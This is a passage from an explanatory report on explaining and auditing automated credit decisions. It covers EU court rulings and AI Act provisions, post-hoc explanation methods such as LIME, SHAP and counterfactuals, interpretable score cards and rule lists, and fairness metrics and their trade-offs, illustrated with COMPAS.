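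The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, even though the company had disclosed nothing more. There were also signs that the company's account was wrong. The information it gave CK showed that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment used to turn her down treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

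CK took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law required the company to disclose.

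The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It can't meet this duty just by sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from this duty. The Court suggested that for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

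The Court based this conclusion mainly on the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision, reasoning that this right can't fully protect someone who doesn't understand the reasons for the decision. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading of Wachter and colleagues, although they were correct that the binding articles never mention an explanation.

The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. EU law therefore rules out the Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. American courts have been more willing to allow secrecy. Górski cites the case of Eric Loomis, in which courts accepted an undisclosed method for predicting reoffending because the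 decision also had a separate rationale.

Under the ruling, CK gets an explanation that she can understand but probably can't verify. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, so if the company misdescribes its procedure, she must rely on an authority or a judge to find out. She has a separate right to see her own data and check that they are correct. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Austrian courts must still decide her case.

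The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court interpreted this condition broadly, holding that an agency's score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But the rule would probably not apply if a loan officer really weighed the score against other evidence. The law may change, since a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

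### Article 86 and the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people an explicit right to explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right still applies when a human is involved in the decision, such as a loan officer who weighs the system's score.

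A lender that bought its model can give such an explanation only if it understands the model's output. Article 13 is meant to help by requiring providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions and to make the systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, but it gives the applicant no direct rights.

The date from which Article 86 applies is harder to determine than it should be. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, contains the amended Article 113. It keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and, for the uses in Annex III, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, it has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. (Prajescu and Confalonieri give the date as 2 August 2027, which doesn't match this text.)

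But Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. A lender could argue that Article 86 therefore covers nothing until December 2027. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have listed Article 86 among the postponed provisions if they had wanted to postpone it. Article 13 has also been postponed, so on the applicant's reading a lender may already owe an explanation that its supplier doesn't yet have to help it produce. The exemption for systems already in use covers the whole Act, so a lender that can rely on it may owe no explanation under Article 86.

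For loans, the question may matter less, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, does provide it. Article 18(8) entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Because automated processing only has to be "involved", the directive also covers cases in which a person makes the final decision.

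Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring. That is probably too strong, since the words "to the extent" mean that Article 86 still applies wherever the directive has a gap. For example, a self-employed person who borrows for her business may not count as a consumer. Most people refused a personal loan, however, should probably look to the directive first.

### Writing explainability as a requirement

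None of these laws specifies the content of the letter in a form that someone could test. The lender has to do that itself. Köhl and colleagues, in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), propose that such a requirement should state for whom the system is to be explainable, which aspect of it needs explaining, and in what context. The lender might write:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
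| For whom | People refused a personal loan, with no training in statistics |
| Of what | Why this person's score was above the threshold, and one change that would have brought it below |
| In what context | A letter that arrives with the refusal, for someone reading alone at home |
| Check | Of 100 applicants who read their own letter, at least 80 can name the main factor and the change |

The requirement would be different for a loan officer, who has the customer in front of him and a few minutes to decide, and mainly needs to know which facts the model didn't take into account. A regulator would want to know how the model treats whole groups, and would have weeks and trained staff to find out.

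The check in the table measures whether readers understood the letter, so it would miss a clear and persuasive letter that misdescribes the model. The lender also needs to test its letters against what the model does. The figure of 80 is a choice, like the five-point limit on the fairness gap, and most of the other 20 may be applicants reading the letter in a second language.

### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals work

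If a model is simple enough, the lender can read the reasons directly from it. Otherwise the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Górski describes three common kinds of method. One approximates the model, another divides its prediction among the features, and the third searches for a change that would reverse the decision. This report later discusses whether their results are faithful to the model.

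LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds a simple local substitute for the model. The program creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, with a little more income here and a little less debt there, and runs the lender's model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If f is the lender's model, g the simple formula, and w(z) the weight of an altered file z, the program looks for the g that minimizes

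Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity.

The penalty keeps the formula short enough to read. Suppose the applicant's predicted risk is 0.6 and, in the formula for files close to hers, each extra €1,000 of income lowers the risk by 0.02, while each extra €1,000 of debt raises it by 0.01. The lender can tell her that income matters more than debt, euro for euro. It shouldn't use the formula to tell her that €15,000 more income would lower her risk to the threshold of 0.3, because the formula describes only files close to her own.

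SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP treats the features as the participants and divides among them the difference between an applicant's prediction and the average prediction. For each feature, it calculates how much adding that feature changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

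Suppose the model uses only income and debt. The predicted risk is 0.3, the average, when neither feature is known. It is 0.5 when only income is known, 0.2 when only debt is known, and 0.6 when both are known.

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
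| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0 |

The two values add up to 0.3, the difference between her risk of 0.6 and the average of 0.3. One of the method's attractions is that it assigns every part of the prediction. But debt receives a value of zero, even though it changes the prediction in both orders. Alone, it lowers the risk, perhaps because people with debts of that size have usually satisfied another lender. Combined with her low income, it raises the risk, and the two effects cancel out.

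A letter that listed only factors with a positive value would leave out debt. The applicant might conclude that her debt played no part, or that repaying some of it would make no difference. Neither conclusion follows, because the calculation compares predictions made with and without information about her debt, and none of the four predictions shows what the model would predict if the debt were smaller.

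With n features in total, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the prediction when the program knows only the features in the set S, |S| is the number of features in that set, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. Two features require four predictions, but 30 require more than a billion, so programs usually take shortcuts or estimate the values from a sample. They also need a rule for what it means not to know a feature, such as averaging over other applicants' debts, and different rules can give different values.

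A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Among altered files for which the model predicts a risk below 0.3, the program searches for the file x′ closest to the applicant's file x. The applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with an income of €27,000 instead of €21,000. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of information in CK's case. It also appeals to lenders, since a single counterfactual reveals very little about the model.

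Usually, however, more than one change would have got her the loan. It may be equally true that she would have got it if her debt had been €2,000 instead of €9,000. Which altered file is closer to hers depends on how the program compares a euro of income with a euro of debt, and somebody at the lender or its software supplier has to choose how it does that. The choice can decide whether she looks for a better-paid job or pays off a card.

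Someone also has to specify which features the program may change. Górski gives the example of an applicant who would have succeeded had she been 50 or younger. She can't change her age, so methods designed to give useful advice suggest something she can do, such as cancelling credit cards. But if her age did count against her, she would need to know that for a discrimination claim, and a lender that allows the program to suggest only practical steps will never tell her.

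### Górski's objection: explanation or justification

Górski accepts that refused applicants are owed reasons but denies that these methods provide them. He argues that technical explanations arose from developers' need to find faults in their models and improve them. When researchers showed lawyers the output of such methods, it looked nothing like the facts, evidence and arguments the lawyers were used to. Banks that give this output to consumers may formally comply with the law without telling them anything they can act on, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

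Górski's alternative uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how that person defends it. The parties to a case expect a judge to write a judgment that connects the facts to the law, not to disclose which neurons fired or what mood she was in. Even when a judge follows an expert's opinion, it isn't enough to write that the expert decided the case. He thinks a bank that relies on a score should meet the same standard by setting out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal.

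A lender might explain in its letter that the loan applicant has €400 a month left after rent and bills, that the instalment would be €350, and that the lender requires a margin of €150. She could dispute any of these figures. She could also cite the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires a lender to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about her financial circumstances. A rule about capital letters would be hard to defend under that standard, however clearly the lender described it.

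Defenders of explanation can accept much of this. Selbst and Barocas had already argued in 2018 that describing a model's rules doesn't justify them, and Vredenburgh asks for normative explanations as well as causal ones. The Court of Justice also ruled that merely communicating a complex formula, a practice Górski criticizes, is not enough. His article doesn't discuss that judgment and relies on earlier rulings that gave applicants less. A counterfactual about income or debt is technical in origin, but a lay reader can understand it and may be able to act on it.

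Their best reply is that a justification can be an excuse if it doesn't have to match what the model did. The lender's letter about the €150 margin might be correct in every figure even though the model refused her because of her postcode. An applicant with the same budget and a different address would then have got the loan, and nothing in the letter would reveal it. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, notes that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified. To do that, they have to know how the system reached it. So it matters that the Court required the procedure and principles "actually applied".

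The comparison with judges also has a weakness. A higher court can overturn a judgment if the judge's stated reasons are bad, and other litigants can rely on those reasons. A refusal letter normally does not bind the lender in the next case. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit false statements. The letters would be fluent and cost almost nothing to write, so it would be even more important for somebody to compare them with the model that made the decision. If the lender had to apply its €150 margin to every applicant, its justification would become a rule that an inspector could test against its other decisions.

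## The view that the model itself must be understandable

If the lender applied its €150 margin to every applicant, the same rule would decide each case and explain the decision, so nobody would need a separate account of the reasons. Some researchers want the whole model to be understandable in this way. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when a decision can seriously affect someone's life, organisations should use an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one. A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret.

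### The case against separate explanations

Many post-hoc explanations come from a second model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that if the imitation matched the original for every loan applicant, the lender could decide with the imitation and discard the original. An imitation that agrees with the original only 90% of the time gives the other 10% of applicants a false explanation, and an applicant can't tell whether she is one of them.

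Even an imitation that always agrees with the model may reach its decisions for different reasons. Suppose the lender's model refuses people with low incomes, most of whom live in a few postcodes. An imitation that uses only postcodes might reproduce nearly every refusal. The lender would then tell applicants that their address counted against them, although the model never used it.

This argument works best against imitations of the model, such as LIME's local formula. A counterfactual is a fact about the model itself, such as an approval when the lender's program runs it on a file with €2,000 of debt. Rudin objects that counterfactuals leave too much out. The smallest sufficient change may differ from one person to the next, and a loan officer who knows something that isn't in the file can't tell how much weight to give that information.

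Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

### Rule lists, score cards and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used a program called CORELS to learn this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

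1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can see that the list counts sex, and can object to it. CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

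If λ is 0.01, another rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The program discards families of lists once it can prove that none of them will beat the best list found so far. It can therefore prove that no other list built from the same conditions does better on this measure.

A score card assigns points instead. Suppose the lender uses the card below for the applicant from the previous section, who earns €21,000, owes €9,000, has just changed jobs and has never missed a payment.

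| Item | Points | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income below €25,000 a year | 3 | 3 |
| Debts above €5,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Less than a year in current job | 2 | 2 |
| Missed payment in the past two years | 4 | 0 |
| Credit record longer than five years | −2 | −2 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

A second table converts points into risk, using the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−(points − 5)/2)):

| Points | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
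|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 8% | 18% | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 82% |

The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 30%, so she needs three points or fewer. Earning €25,000 would be enough, and so would paying her debts down to €5,000. Staying in her job for a year would not, because she would still have four points. She can also work out that the result would have been the same if the lender had mistakenly recorded her income as €12,000. The card's weakness is that it is coarse. Someone who earns €24,900 gets three more points than someone who earns €25,100, although their risks can hardly differ.

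Experts used to write such cards by hand, or fit a statistical model and round its weights to whole numbers. Rounding can ruin the model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Its program finds a small set of features and weights that fits the data well, then collects other sets that fit almost as well. It then multiplies the weights by various factors before rounding them. Multiplied by three, the weights above become 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which preserves more of the differences between them. The formula that converts points to risk then divides by the same factor (the 2 in the loan card's formula).

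An additive model replaces the few coarse steps with a separate curve or staircase for each feature:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)))),

where x₁ to xₙ are the applicant's features, each f converts one feature into points, and b is a constant. A person can inspect each curve separately. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a version for home loans with 23 features in ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. They forced some curves to run in one direction only, so that, for example, a longer credit history can't raise the predicted risk. But a plain additive model can't represent a feature whose effect depends on another, such as debt that is dangerous only for people with low incomes. It needs an extra term for the pair, and each such term makes it harder to follow.

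### Why a simple model may lose little accuracy

Many people assume that simpler models predict less accurately. Rudin criticizes a diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, because the diagram was not based on data.

Her alternative starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as the models whose training loss stays below a chosen limit. Let F be all the models under consideration, L(f) the loss of model f on the training data (for instance, its share of errors), f* the best model in F and ε a small margin. The set is then

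R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

If the best model misclassifies 26% of past borrowers and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 27%.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions for proving that this set contains a simple model before anyone has found one. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones, much as a staircase can follow a curve. If the set is large enough to contain a complicated model and every model near it, at least one of those nearby models is likely to be simple.

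Rudin (2025) adds in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise makes the set of about equally accurate models large. Two borrowers with identical files may repay differently because one later falls ill, and no model can predict that from an application form. A complicated model tends to fit such accidents in the training data and then do worse on new cases, so analysts have to choose a simpler one anyway.

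A lender can get a hint of whether its own set is large by training several kinds of model and comparing their performance. Liu and colleagues did something similar with score cards that predict whether a bank's customers will open an account after a marketing call. They measured each card's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their twelve best cards had AUCs between 0.765 and 0.772 on new data, although one counted whether the bank had called a landline and another counted whether the customer had retired.

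Models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about a particular loan applicant. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't justify refusing her if the lender could have chosen an equally accurate model that would have approved her. Semenova and colleagues suggest that the set of equally accurate models may also contain some that meet fairness constraints.

### What the comparisons found

Angelino and colleagues found that short rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS and random forests, a standard opaque method, on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin reports that the list above and COMPAS also had similar rates of false positives and false negatives, so the courts seem to have gained little from the 130 inputs. But the list also makes about as many mistakes as COMPAS, and readability alone doesn't correct them.

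Evidence closer to the lender's problem comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the company behind the main US credit score. FICO released about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit and asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it. Some built interpretable models instead. Chen and colleagues later compared their own entry with other methods:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
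| Additive model in ten groups | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression, prepared features | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (many combined decision trees), prepared features | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, original features | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Two-rule method from IBM | 71.1% | 0.621 |

"Prepared" means that Chen and colleagues first divided each feature into ranges. This mattered more than the choice among the top three models, whose differences are within the variation between test samples.

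IBM's team won first place with an entry that *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes as two rules with three conditions each. The paper puts the entry's accuracy at 72%, against about 74% for the best model. The two rules divide applicants into two groups but hardly rank them, a weakness that appears in the last column of the table but not in the accuracy figure. A lender that refuses people above 30% risk instead of 50% needs a ranking.

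Chen and colleagues tested their own invention, so an outside comparison is useful. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) built a traditional score card on the same FICO data and found that more complex models did only slightly better. The best was a logistic regression with curved effects, which is a kind of additive model. They attribute the score card's success to simple data and careful manual preparation, and expect machine learning to have a larger advantage once lenders use bank transactions and other outside sources.

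Recent results on other tables of data are mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) compares opaque models with interpretable ones on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. On six datasets, the best interpretable model came within 0.02 of the best opaque one or slightly beat it. On the seventh, it scored 0.878 against 0.942. Plain logistic regression did far worse on three datasets, scoring only 0.224 on one. The strongest interpretable model was usually a neural network designed for the paper, which is far more complex than a scorecard whose points an applicant can add up.

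Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods only with each other, on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset didn't predict which method would perform best. A lender that tries one simple model without success therefore has little evidence about whether another would work. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

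Opaque methods have advanced since the FICO competition. Some researchers now use tabular foundation models, large pretrained networks that they apply to new tables. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) is part of an effort to build interpretable versions. Some of these produce additive models, and others base their predictions explicitly on past cases.

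Small differences in accuracy can still matter to a lender. Among the 2,000 applicants in groups A and B, one percentage point of accuracy is 20 decisions. At the profit and loss per loan assumed earlier, 20 bad loans would cost the lender more than twice as much as 20 wrongful refusals. Either loss may be reasonable in exchange for a model people can check, but someone has to agree to bear it.

### Secrets, gaming and unreadable inputs

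Rudin regards trade secrecy as the one obstacle that only policy can remove. She notes that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. A company that charges for each prediction has little reason to sell a model that customers could copy out on paper.

She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should use an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are. This is easier to turn into a rule. Before using an opaque model, the lender would train a rule list, a score card and an additive model on the same data, and report each one's accuracy, AUC and gap in wrongful refusals between groups. Under the stronger version, a regulator would also have to define "equally well" by choosing ε.

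Lenders also fear that applicants will game a published card. Rudin replies that a well-designed score can improve only if the person becomes more creditworthy. That is plausible for missed payments, but an applicant could get her debts below €5,000 by moving some into her partner's name. Angelino and colleagues acknowledge that their rule lists predict outcomes without identifying causes. People can manipulate features that merely predict repayment, so the lender would have to check the facts or choose features that are hard to fake.

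A readable model can also use inputs that people can't interpret. On one of Liu and colleagues' cards for the FICO data, six of the ten points an applicant can collect depend on her "external risk estimate", which is a summary of other risk markers. She can follow the card and still not know why the estimate is low. An interpretability requirement therefore has to cover the features as well as the formula.

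Understandable models are harder still to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of an image with examples from training. Such a network classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on. But they also learn what counts as a resemblance, so a user can see that the network matched two heads without learning why.

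Even a short card can mislead. An applicant may take the two points for a new job to mean that changing jobs causes default, and a loan officer may trust the card too much because he can follow it. Billa and colleagues measured interpretability by features such as the size of a decision tree, which doesn't show that anyone understood the result. Testing understanding requires experiments with users, which a later section covers.

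### When a language model takes part

A lender can now give a large language model the whole application, including bank statements and letters, and ask for a decision. Nobody can follow how the model reaches that decision as they can with a scorecard. The model can also write out reasons, but nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind the decision, so Rudin's objection to separate explanations applies to them too.

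Her view still allows the lender to use the language model for part of the work. The model could read the payslips and statements and fill in the five items on the card. The card would determine the decision, and the model would then draft the letter. The applicant could compare the recorded income with her payslip and add up the points herself. A simple program could check that the letter lists the same items and points as the card. The language model might still misread a document, but the mistake would be about a fact the applicant knows and can correct.

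This arrangement gives up any other useful information the language model might have drawn from the documents. If the lender thinks that matters, it can run the card and the language model on the same past applications and publish both results, as Rudin's weaker rule would require. If the language model predicts default clearly better than the card, the lender's analysts can look for the pattern it uses and try adding it to the card as a sixth item. Rudin argues that interpretable models can often use such patterns too. If the analysts can't identify the pattern, the lender has to decide whether better predictions justify refusing people for reasons it can't state.

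## The view that fairness must be measured and kept within limits

A lender can count whom its model refuses and how often the model is wrong, even when nobody can explain the refusals. Some researchers, lawyers and regulators consider such counts the best evidence of whether a system treats people fairly. They want organisations to choose a fairness metric, a formula that compares a model's decisions or errors between groups or between similar individuals. Organisations would then have to change the model if the result went beyond a set limit.

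### The case for counting outcomes

In the 1980s, a British medical school with too many applicants built a computer program from its earlier admission decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that those decisions had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and that the program reproduced the bias. An explanation of a single rejection would have listed facts from one applicant's file, each of which might have looked reasonable. Comparing the admission rates of equally qualified men and women could have exposed the pattern.

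Bias can also enter through the definition of success. In another of Zuiderveen Borgesius's examples, a company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live farther from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better. A simple model would show the lateness rule, and most readers would find it sensible. Someone would have to compare the groups to see the rule's effect on one of them.

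The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful because they excluded black workers at a higher rate than white workers and were not significantly related to doing the job well. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule or model that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group.

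*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) applies the principle to AI. Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), warns that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain. Even then, the law allows the tool to be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

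A numerical limit is also easier to enforce than a duty to explain. A regulator who reads explanations has to judge whether each one is honest and whether its reasons are good. With the lender's figures, the regulator can recalculate the gap between groups and compare it with the limit. But somebody must first choose the metric, and different metrics reflect different ideas of justice.

### Six definitions of fairness

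In the formulas below, D = 1 means the lender refuses an applicant, and D = 0 means it approves her. Y = 1 means she would default, R is her score and G is her group. P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "among those with".

The simplest metric compares approval rates:

selection-rate ratio = P(D = 0 | G = A) / P(D = 0 | G = B),

where B is the group with the higher rate. In hiring, US agencies have used a threshold for this ratio since their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under this four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio ignores who would repay. It expresses the idea that opportunities should be spread evenly, and it appeals most to people who think that the groups' different repayment records are themselves a result of injustice.

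Equal error rates take repayment into account:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Applicants who would repay then face the same risk of wrongful refusal in either group, and those who would default have the same chance of being refused. The idea is that people who would behave alike deserve the same treatment, so one group shouldn't bear more of the mistakes.

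Equal precision starts from the decision instead:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

The lender then has equally strong grounds for its refusals in both groups. Calibration extends this to every score:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B) = r.

A score of 0.3 then means a 30% risk for everyone who receives it. Both metrics reflect the idea that the lender should judge people only by the evidence about their risk.

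Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), compares people instead of groups. For scores, it requires that

|R(x) − R(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d measures how different applicants x and x′ are and L is a constant. (Here the bars mean the size of the difference.) This is the old principle of treating like cases alike. The difficulty lies in d, because someone has to decide which differences between applicants matter for a loan.

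Kusner and colleagues defined counterfactual fairness in 2017. It requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of refusal had she belonged to the other group:

P(D(A) = 1 | x, g) = P(D(B) = 1 | x, g),

where x is her file, g her actual group, and D(A) and D(B) the decisions she would have received as a member of A or B. The idea is that the trait should not cause the refusal. Changing the entry for sex on the form is not a sufficient test, because a woman who had been born a man might also have had a different income and career. The lender therefore needs a causal model of how sex affects income, and its records alone rarely establish one.

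### A model that is fair and unfair at once

Suppose the lender trains another model for new applicants, again with 1,000 in each group. This time half of group A and a fifth of group B would default, so group A now has more defaults.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Refused, would default | 400 | 160 |
| Refused, would repay | 100 | 40 |
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 760 |
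| Approved, then default | 100 | 40 |
| Defaulters caught | 80% | 80% |
| Precision (refused people who would default) | 80% | 80% |
| Good payers wrongly refused | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Approval rate | 50% | 80% |

The lender's refusals are equally reliable in both groups, and it catches the same share of defaulters in each. But good payers in group A are four times as likely to be refused as those in the other group. The ratio of approval rates is 50/80, or 0.625, which fails the four-fifths rule.

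The gap follows from the other figures. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of defaulters caught and v the precision. In a group of N people, the model catches t·p·N defaulters. They make up a share v of everyone refused, so the number of good payers refused is t·p·N·(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)·N people who would repay gives the share of good payers wrongly refused:

f = p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v · t.

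For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If two groups have the same t and v but different base rates, f must differ between them, unless the model refuses no good payer or catches no defaulter. This is true of any algorithm, because the identity follows from counting people. To reduce wrongful refusals in group A to 5% at the same precision, the lender would have to catch only 20% of the defaulters there, which would increase bad loans in group A from 100 to 400.

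Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for good payers in both groups (call it x), and the same average score for defaulters in both groups (call it y). With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

(1 − p)·x + p·y = p, and therefore p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

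Because x and y are the same for both groups, p must be the same too. The one exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0, y is 1 and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can approximately hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

### COMPAS

Both proofs grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years.

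| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, by official records | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the second row and concluded that the tool was biased against black people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, emphasized the last row and replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for everyone. Many later accounts give only one side of the dispute. *Multi-Level Fairness Framework*, a master's thesis (Sethia, 2021), lists COMPAS among the failures of machine learning because of the racial gap among people who did not reoffend, but does not mention precision.

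Both sides calculated correctly. With base rates of 51% and 39%, no imperfect tool could have had equal precision and equal error rates. But this doesn't show that the gap was just, because official records include only the offences that police detect. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with average crime levels will record more crime there than elsewhere. If the police watched black residents of Broward County more closely, the records would overstate the difference in base rates, and the tool's apparent precision for black defendants would be too high.

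### Living with the conflict

The identity rules out exact equality, but a legal limit would normally allow some difference. Bell and colleagues argued in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that when a small margin is allowed, many models can often satisfy several metrics at once. The gap is small when base rates are close. If 22% of group A and 20% of group B would default, and t and v stay at 80%, the shares of good payers refused are 5.6% and 5%. Better information also narrows the gap. With the original base rates of 50% and 20%, raising the precision to 95% would reduce the shares to 4.2% and 1.1%, a difference within the five-point limit in the lender's earlier requirement. So the lender may be able to reduce the conflict, but not eliminate it, by paying for better data.

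Where a serious conflict remains, an organisation can choose the metric according to who suffers from each mistake. A court that detains people based on a score should worry most about those who would not have reoffended. A lender has to weigh wrongful refusals against loans that leave borrowers in debt. Organisations often struggle with this choice. The nine people Sethia interviewed at the Dutch bank ING about three of its models needed help thinking about fairness at all, defining it for a particular model, and discussing it across professions. Sethia argues that without a definition, a team that applies a bias-reduction tool can't know whether it is solving the right problem.

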